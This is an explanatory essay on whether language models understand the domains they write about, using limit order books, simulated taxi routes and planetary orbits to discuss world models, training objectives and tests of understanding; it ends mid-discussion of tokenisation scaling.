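# Whether language models understand the domains they work in, and how to design systems that depend less on the answer

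## What it means to understand a domain

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, write about share prices, chemical reactions and case law much as people in those fields do. Researchers disagree about what explains this fluency. Some think the models have learned, at least in part, how markets or molecules behave. Others think they have learned only how people write about them, and that the difference will show when a question departs from what people usually write.

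Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) write in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* that AI researchers used to agree that their systems did not understand the data they processed, but that large language models ended this agreement. In a 2022 survey of 480 natural language processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

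### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection carries a number, its weight. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Developers feed it examples, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights so that the error shrinks. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples are text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, which software has cut into tokens (whole words or parts of words). At each position the network computes a quantity that Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write as

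P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

or in words, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might rate "be" highest. To write, the model adds a likely token to the text, takes the longer text as its new input and computes again.

This objective contains nothing about markets. A sentence that begins "The central bank raised interest rates and bond prices" will often continue with "fell". A network can learn to predict that word by storing the wording of many similar sentences, or by representing the relation between rates and prices and deriving the word from it, and the training error is the same either way.

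Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then reward it for responses that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems correctly. Developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, too. "Trained to predict the next word" is an incomplete description of current models, because part of their training rewards correct answers in fields where software can check them.

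### State, rules and interventions

The dynamics of a domain are how its state changes over time and in response to interventions. The state is the set of current facts that, together with the system's rules, determine what can happen next and how likely it is. A limit order book, the list of outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset at each price, is small enough to illustrate all of this. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a survey of research on the subject, reported that more than half of markets use one.

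Traders act on the book with three kinds of order. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book until somebody trades against it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The trader can count on the trade, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Types of Orders* warns that the price is not guaranteed. A cancellation withdraws a waiting limit order. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the best ask, and the average of the two is the mid-price. Orders at the same price form a queue, and the earliest order trades first.

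Suppose buyers are bidding for 150 shares at $10.00 and 300 at $9.99, while sellers are offering 100 shares at $10.02 and 200 at $10.03. Each row below starts from this same order book.

| Event | Best bid | Best ask | Mid-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting book) | $10.00 | $10.02 | $10.010 |
| Market order to buy 60 shares | $10.00 | $10.02 (40 shares left) | $10.010 |
| Market order to buy 100 shares | $10.00 | $10.03 | $10.015 |
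| Limit order to buy 50 shares at $10.01 | $10.01 | $10.02 | $10.015 |
| Cancellation of all 150 shares at $10.00 | $9.99 | $10.02 | $10.005 |

Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2024), in *Limit Order Book Simulations*, write the state at time t as

Sₜ(x) = (Bₜ, Aₜ, v_b,ₜ(x), v_a,ₜ(x))

where B and A are the best bid and best ask, and the two v terms give the volume waiting to buy and to sell at distance x from the mid-price. The book then moves by Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + 𝒟ₜ(Sₜ). The operator 𝒟 covers eight kinds of event: a market order, a cancellation, a limit order inside the gap between bid and ask, and a limit order outside it, each on the buying or the selling side.

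The randomness in 𝒟 comes from which order arrives next, and that depends on people and their trading programs. Once an order arrives, the exchange's matching rule determines its effect on the visible book, as in the table. Many markets also allow hidden orders, so part of the state can't be seen. Even someone who understood a market perfectly would therefore have to forecast in probabilities, and a single wrong forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster doesn't understand the market.

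The effects of an intervention are harder to predict. When a trader buys 100 shares, the table gives the mechanical effect, but other traders see the purchase and may cancel their orders or add new ones. Past data do not directly show what they would have done without it because, as Jain and colleagues point out, each security's price has followed only one path. Researchers therefore have to model the reaction, and models with the same matching rule can predict different reactions. In the simplest models, orders arrive independently, so an extra purchase does not lead to others. In a Hawkes process, each order can raise the rate at which others follow. Real orders come in clusters, which independent arrivals cannot explain. Yet a model with purely random arrivals reproduced the average shape of the book and the statistics of order arrivals fairly well. A model can therefore match a market's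 ordinary statistics and still be wrong about how the market responds to an order.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), a group from psychology, philosophy and computer science, centre their framework on the same gap between matching the data and having the rule. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and they ask which system and which target each claim of understanding concerns.

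Their main example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of distances and times from past observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION scores 76%, because its formula leaves out air friction, which affected the observations in the table. Two fictional scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the programs but could disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark might choose LOOK-UP because it scores higher, while Dr Decode could prefer EQUATION because its formula captures something of the process that generated the data.

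They disagree about what understanding is. On a model-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system has inside it, such as a world model, which is an internal representation of the target's state and rules that the system uses to predict. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, so on this account EQUATION understands better, whatever the two programs score. On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. This account need not favour LOOK-UP, because the assessment may have covered too little. If both programs are asked about a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION still answers while LOOK-UP fails.

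The example draws on two older thought experiments. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions for answering Chinese messages. Searle held that even if the replies are faultless, the person understands none of them. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant store of possible exchanges and returning the reply filed there. Language models are not literally Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited, so a serious sceptic needs a subtler claim than that the models recite stored text.

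The evidence each account relies on can mislead. A system may contain an internal representation that it doesn't use. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if he constantly misapplied it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in his brain. A system can also score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

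Many positions combine the two accounts. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and the target, and reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn unifies different phenomena only weakly. Chen and colleagues also list two requirements that can be added to either account, the right causal history and subjective experience. The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning falls under the first. For a question such as what a purchase does to an order book, the model-based and ability-based accounts matter most, since they concern whether the answer is right and why.

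### The model alone and the model with tools

Claims about "AI" also refer to different kinds of systems, which Chen and colleagues divide into four levels. A base system is a general technique or class of models, such as "language models" in the question "Do language models understand language?" A trained system is one particular model with its weights fixed. An embedded system is that model with access to outside resources while it runs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person's step-by-step prompts. A distributed system is the model and its resources treated as one unit, and the understanding need not lie in any single part.

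With the starting book, a trader who bought 150 shares at once would pay $1,503.50, because 100 shares are offered at $10.02 and the remaining 50 would be bought at $10.03. A model that replies $1,503.00 has priced every share at the best ask and ignored how few shares are offered there. The same model could be connected to a program that applies the exchange's matching rule, and to a checker, meaning code outside the model that rejects any answer the program does not reproduce. The checker would then block the wrong total, as long as the model passed the order to the program correctly.

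On an ability-based account, the combined system can now do something that the model could not do alone. On a model-based account, the program explicitly represents the matching rule, but the model's weights have not changed. It would be a mistake to credit the model with the combined system's score, or to call the combined system unreliable because the model fails by itself. The improvement is also limited to one target, the matching rule, because the program contains nothing about how other traders would react to the purchase. Outsiders testing a commercial product may not even know whether they are testing a single model or a combined system, since a service sold under one name can route questions among several models and tools.

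### What would have happened if things had been different

Philosophers of science have a test that suits both accounts. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows that an outcome was to be expected and also answers "what if things had been different" questions, by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength is E = λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the density of charge, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Being able to recite this formula is not enough to work out the field when the wire changes shape. Someone who can derive it from Coulomb's law, the underlying law of electric force, can also work out the field of a loop or a flat sheet, and knows that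 painting the wire another colour would not change the field.

The changes Woodward has in mind are interventions, which manipulate one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor. Observing that two things go together is weaker evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that when more volume is waiting to buy than to sell, the mid-price is more likely to rise next. That regularity does not establish whether the price would also rise if one trader placed a large buy order just to create the imbalance. The test also allows for degrees. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch, gives correct answers until the stretch is long enough to break the spring. A system's grasp of a market could likewise hold over some range of changes and fail beyond it.

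The two sides of the dispute predict different results on this test. In Millière and Buckner's account, sceptics hold that language models interpolate, so they perform well on cases similar enough to their training examples and unreliably on cases with little or no support in the training data. The opposing view is that a model has learned the rule, or something close to it, and will succeed wherever the rule holds.

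Presenting the starting book under another company's name, or as a paragraph instead of a list, changes neither its state nor the correct answer. A model that works from the state should therefore perform about as well, while one that depends on familiar phrasing should get worse as the wording departs from it. Sceptics already point to cases where superficial changes to a task made performance collapse.

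New cases are like the time missing from LOOK-UP's table. An order book with unusual quantities or many more price levels follows the same matching rule, so a model that has the rule should handle it, while one that interpolates between examples should fail when a case is far enough from them. In practice, it is hard to know which cases are new, because a model may have already seen a supposedly new problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about their training data. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a system that has the right rule can still give a wrong answer after an arithmetic mistake.

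Interventions should distinguish the views most clearly, because the usual continuation and the correct one can differ. Market commentary commonly pairs buying with rising prices. In the starting book, a market order for 60 shares leaves the best ask at $10.02, and an order for 100 moves it to $10.03. If 500 shares had been waiting at $10.02, the order for 100 would not have moved it either. A model that reproduces the usual association will report a rise each time, while one that represents the book will report a rise only when the order takes every share waiting at $10.02.

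## Arguments from how language models are trained

Some researchers hold that the way developers train a language model already settles whether it can understand what it writes about. The best-known argument for this view is that of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). It runs as follows:

1. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
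2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. A language model's training data contain only form.
4. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to recover the relation.
5. A system that learns only by predicting text therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

In their notation, meaning is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can convey with it. Understanding e means working out i.

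Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) illustrates the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. A may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

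One objection is that real models see far more text than the octopus does. Bender and Koller answer that people keep saying new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This answer assumes that the octopus can only memorise replies, not work them out, which is the point in dispute.

Bender and Koller also apply the argument to computer code. They argue that a model that has read every Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, but has never seen what the programs return, cannot learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

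The concession applies to part of what happens in a market. A log that lists each order with the order book before and after it contains inputs and outputs of the exchange's matching rule, so by Bender and Koller's own reasoning, a suitably equipped learner could learn the rule from it. The log contains much less information about why traders sent their orders.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its slogan. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random) because it stitches together sequences of words according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that readers find the output coherent because people automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions behind any text in their own language. They also claim that no model of the world lies behind the output,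 because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a stronger reason to doubt that a language model has anything to communicate than to doubt that it could represent how interest rates affect bond prices.

### What predicting text rewards

The goal used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a common argument that assumes it does. The argument is that language models cannot reason because developers pretrain them to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all they do. This also overlooks the later stages of training.

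Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make a positive argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They compare text with measurements of the moon. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Human concepts produced the text that models learn from, so the text contains clues to how those concepts relate. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a result from dynamical systems showing that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many. A network that predicts market reports might likewise come to represent rates, profits and prices, because doing so reduces its prediction error.

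A learner can predict the positions of the planets without knowing about gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the progress of human understanding as a series of ever more compact causal models, such as the progression from Ptolemy's epicycles, a system of circles moving on circles, to Newton's laws. Training that rewards only predicted positions doesn't favor Newton's law of gravity if epicycles fit the data equally well. Researchers have since trained networks on simulated orbits to see which kind of rule they learn.

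Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one part of meaning, entailment, can be recovered from an ideal language model, one that has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly. One sentence entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The proof assumes that writers follow basic principles of cooperative communication, such as avoiding redundancy. Somebody who has written "all the shares were sold" has little reason to add "some of the shares were sold", so the low probability of the addition is a clue to the entailment. Real models and real writers are not ideal. Entailment also relates sentences to each other, so Bender and Koller could accept the proof and still deny that the model connects words with the world.

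Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word can have meaning without being connected to an object. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. On the conceptual-role view, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Most people cannot say what force and mass ultimately are, but those who know that force equals mass times acceleration know something about both. Text is full of such relations. In finance, for example, "yield", "coupon" and "maturity" make sense only together. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can determine whether a given model has the right relations only by examining its internal states. They conclude that a model's training data and architecture cannot establish that it lacks meaning. By the same reasoning, neither can establish that it has any.

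Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. Millière and Buckner list several difficulties for the conceptual-role view. If every relation contributes to meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of everything. Ned Block's original version also required links to perception and action, which a text model does not have in any straightforward sense. And the correlations in text may only imitate the inferential relations the view requires.

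Other philosophers argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has passed his name on, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. Critics reply that passing on a name requires the intention to use it as others do, and some defenders answer that mechanical repetition is enough. What counts as evidence depends on the theory of meaning one starts from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ellie Pavlick's position that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

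### Predicting errors from the training objective

The training objective can also help to predict where a model will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took their method from cognitive science, where researchers explain an intelligent system by the problems it developed to solve. For example, birds that bury seeds and dig them up months later have better spatial memory than related species that rely on this less. For language models, the problem is next-word prediction (autoregression). McCoy and colleagues therefore expected accuracy to depend on how common a task is in internet text and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, and to depend less on the probability of the input.

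They tested this on tasks where probability should not matter. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes a shift of 13 and a shift of 2, but people on internet forums often use 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common as 2 in internet text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did much better with 13. Its accuracy with a shift of 13 was still only 51% when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and it fell to 13% when the message was an improbable string of words. With a shift of 12, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result with 7/5 and 31. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test,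 so trouble with spelling does not explain the cipher results.

Bayes' rule shows why a probable answer has an advantage. For a fixed input,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor alone should determine the output. But a trained network estimates that factor imperfectly and leaves some probability on several outputs. The second factor, how common each output is in general, then helps determine which one the network produces. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it multiplied the two factors, not that it actually does so.

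The order book gives an example, with invented numbers. The earlier order to buy 60 shares left the best ask unchanged. Suppose a model's reading of the book favours "unchanged" over "rises" by 4 to 1, but in market commentary "rises" follows buying ten times as often as "unchanged" does. Together these favour "rises" by 10 to 4, so the model answers wrongly even though it read the book correctly. If its reading favoured "unchanged" by 20 to 1, it would answer correctly. This is why McCoy and colleagues say that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that such cases are impossible.

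### What training on checkable answers changes

The later training uses reinforcement learning on answers that software can check, which *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes as a move from solely minimising prediction error to maximising reward. A wrong total gets no reward, however often people have written it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way without first having it imitate example answers, and the model began to reflect on and verify its own work. Its text was also hard to read and mixed languages, as one might expect when correctness shapes the output more than resemblance to human writing does.

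Reinforcement learning undermines the premise that models learn only from form. When a checker runs a model's code and rewards correct output, the training depends on what the code does, which was missing from the Java example. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument that training on human preferences can favour internal states that help a model get facts right, and so give those states the function of representing the world. On this argument, a model can represent the world without having a body or learning from pictures.

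Some of the old pattern remained after the new training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of their study on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letters. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order looked no harder than ordinary sorting until all the words began with the same letter. These percentages describe a model from September 2024, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Testing harder versions of a task is still useful, because a test that is too easy can hide a model's dependence on familiar text.

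Reinforcement learning is also limited to what a checker can verify. Software can verify a total or the result of a matching rule, but not what a share would have cost if a particular fund had not bought it, because that never happened.

### Two markets with the same record

Imagine two markets, A and B, in which good or bad news about a company arrives in some hours. After good news, market orders to buy exceed market orders to sell by 10,000 shares, and the price rises by 5 cents on average. After bad news, both effects are reversed. Let N be +1 for good news and −1 for bad, let Q be the excess of buying in thousands of shares, and let e be random variation. The price change ΔP, in cents, follows these rules:

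- Market A: news causes buying, and buying moves the price. Q = 10N and ΔP = 0.5Q + e.
- Market B: news causes buying and separately moves the price. Q = 10N and ΔP = 5N + e.

Since Q is always 10N, the two rules give identical records, and journalists in both markets would write that shares rose as investors bought on good news. Now a pension fund buys 10,000 shares in an hour without news, because its members have paid in their contributions.

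| Hour | Excess of buying | Average price change in A | Average price change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +10,000 shares | +5 cents | +5 cents |
| Bad news | −10,000 shares | −5 cents | −5 cents |
| No news, pension fund buys | +10,000 shares | +5 cents | 0 |

In market B, the fund may briefly use up the cheapest offers, but sellers return at the old price because nothing about the company has changed. No learner, human or machine, could predict the last row from records of the first two, and a larger network or more of the same data would not help.

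But text also includes economists' studies of purchases that had nothing to do with news, such as purchases by index funds, which buy a company's shares when it joins the index. A language model could learn from these studies that the cause of a purchase matters. Whether it uses this or repeats the usual commentary depends on the model.

Even finding the right cause does not produce a permanent rule. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of a new policy. The equations summarise what people did under the old policy. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore what they choose, so the fitted numbers change too. One of his examples was that unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government keeps inflation high to exploit this, firms and workers come to expect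 it and allow for it in prices and wages, and the gain in employment fades.

In market A, the figure of half a cent per thousand shares depends on how sellers behave. If the pension fund buys on the first of every month, sellers will learn to have extra shares on offer that day, and the price will move less. In market B, suppose funds read the old record and start buying to push prices up. Once half of the hours with heavy buying contain no news, the average rise in such hours falls from 5 cents to 2.5. A model that learned either relation from old text would be wrong about the new market, and so would an economist who had read nothing newer.

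### Why understanding a market may not help to forecast it

Traders' reactions to what they expect also make prices hard to forecast. If everyone could see that a $10 share would cost $11 tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price was close to $11. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information, and distinguishes three versions of the claim, in which that information is past prices, all public information, or private information as well. Most of what a language model reads in training is public. To the extent that prices already reflect it, even a model that understood it perfectly would have little advantage in forecasting them.

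If a company has an even chance of winning a contract, and its shares will be worth $12 if it wins and $8 if it loses, the price should be $10 now, leaving aside any reward for risk. An analyst who understands the company completely can explain that price and say how either result would change it, but will correctly guess whether it will rise or fall only half the time.

Markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) reasoned that if prices reflected all information, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then have no research to reflect. In their model, prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, because random changes in supply obscure the rest. If research costs $1,000 and brings in $1,500, more traders will do it, and their competition will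 reduce the return until it just covers the cost. Some forecasting advantage can therefore survive, but it tends to be small and to go to those who have paid for the research. A language model that makes reading company reports cheap should help its first users most, because prices will reflect what it extracts once many traders use it.

Even a long run of failed forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a model does not understand a market. Successful forecasts can also mislead. If 1,024 people each make ten forecasts by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. A forecaster who always predicts that shares will rise over the year will look good in a long boom. In the two imaginary markets, the rule that prices rise in hours of heavy buying works equally well until somebody buys without news, so until then nobody can tell from its success which market the forecaster is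 in. Asking what would happen to the price if the pension fund bought is a better test of understanding, provided that the questioner has an independent way to know the answer.

Theory can show that certain records do not contain the answer to certain questions, as with the two markets. It can also prove limits on computation. Millière and Buckner note that the networks behind current language models cannot solve some problems unless developers change the design or let the model write out intermediate steps. Theory cannot establish which of the many rules that fit the training data a particular network has acquired, or whether the network will apply that rule when familiar wording suggests a different answer. Researchers can check these facts about a trained network most directly in small artificial worlds whose rules they wrote.

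## Models trained on simulated worlds with known rules

Researchers who write a simulation know its rules exactly and its state at every moment. They can generate millions of histories, train a network only on those, and compare its predictions with the right answers. In a real market, nobody can look up the correct probability that the next order will be a cancellation. Researchers using a simulation also know everything in the training data, so they can be sure that a test case is new.

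Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind current language models, but they weren't trained on English. Their tokens represent turns at street corners, positions of planets or orders in an order book.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, and each token allowed in a state leads to exactly one next state. For taxi rides in Manhattan, the state is the taxi's current intersection and destination, the tokens are directions such as north or southwest, and the street map determines where each direction leads.

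Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if its set of possible next tokens is exactly right after every history. But a model that has recovered none of it can still score almost perfectly on the simplest test, which counts how often the model's predicted turn is legal. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

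The two tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one history but not the other.

The starting order book from the first section had 100 shares on offer at $10.02. Suppose that in one history, a seller adds 50 shares at that price and then cancels them. In another, a buyer takes 40 of the original shares and a seller then offers 40 more. Both histories end with the same volumes in the book, so the same orders and cancellations are possible next. A model fails the compression test if it treats a cancellation of 100 shares as possible after one history but not the other.

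For the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues mapped 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained separate models on shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes and random walks. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. For origins and destinations that were not paired in training, the shortest-route model produced the shortest route 97% of the time, but it scored only 0.10 for compression, where 1 is perfect. The random-walk model scored 0.50 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction.

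They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The weakness became apparent when the models had to handle detours. Without detours, the shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time. This rate fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model did much better. Even when they replaced 75% of its turns, 51% of its routes were valid. Random walks visit places that sensible routes avoid, so they contain more information about the map.

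A model can contain an accurate map even when the map reconstructed from its routes is wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When the taxi is late in a ride but still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data, the pattern for its true position weakens and the patterns for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference greatly reduced the probability the model assigned to illegal turns.

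They also reexamined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of rides they inspected, the activations identified the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, without changing the routes so far, cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A model can therefore score low because continuing the route is hard, even if it has placed both rides at the same intersection. This defends the taxi model on a model-based account of understanding. The defence is weaker on an ability-based account, because a passenger facing a detour still gets an unreliable route.

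Ordinary training does little to make a transformer represent an intersection the same way whatever route led there. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that because a transformer can consult any earlier token each time it makes a prediction, training puts no particular pressure on it to condense the past into a summary of the present state. They add a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a transformer meets both objectives perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the taxi task from a simpler change, training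 the model to predict several tokens ahead. A poor score is therefore partly a result of the training method, and a different method can improve it.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model carries over to a new task. They use Kepler and Newton as an example. Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's laws explain why the orbits are ellipses and also apply to problems about forces, which Kepler's geometry doesn't cover.

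They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) to predict the next positions. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems not in its training data. They accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). The model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

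To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics or something else, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to infer when the data allow several. The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the state that a model with the right rules should use. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
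2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a linear function of the state as the output.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Check which inputs receive similar predictions from one copy after another, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple predictor that is given the true state.

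Many rules can fit a hundred examples, so no single set of predictions is correct. But whatever the dataset, a model that works from the state should treat inputs with similar states similarly.

This is easiest to see in their simplest world, a line of five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays. The agent starts at position 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If a dataset labels the first sequence 1, a copy that works from positions will also give the second sequence a 1. Vafa and colleagues compute two scores from such comparisons:

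R-IB = the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − the probability that two inputs with different states get the same prediction

They then rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gives every input the same answer does well on R-IB and badly on D-IB, so neither score is enough alone. On the line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, even though its most likely next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from each step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits Teoh and colleagues' explanation that nothing pushes a transformer to form such a summary.

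Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models keep only as much of the state as they need to tell which moves are legal. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow exactly the same moves, and the models confused these positions with one another more than they confused positions with different legal moves. Similarly, a network trained to output the whole board in the game Othello often got the board wrong, yet the legal moves on the wrong board matched those on the right one. A model of an order book could also keep only enough information to tell which actions are legal. Cancelling 100 shares is legal whether 200 or 300 are waiting, but the difference matters to someone who wants to buy 250.

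In the orbit experiment, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers then trained it on forces directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

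In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance and the second mass. The same program recovered Newton's law in all five samples when they ran it on the predictions of an oracle that estimated each force from the two most similar known states, so neither the symbolic regression nor a shortage of examples caused the failure.

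### What it took to get forces out of a transformer

The orbit model failed partly because of choices its designers made before training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that different choices gave very different results.

Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Each bin began training with a random internal code, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from codes to coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way was a fuzzy cloud of points. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a model with distorted distances can hardly compute it.

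They measured how this depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D in a simpler world, where a point swings back and forth along a line. For the smaller models they tested, the error in the learned coordinates followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

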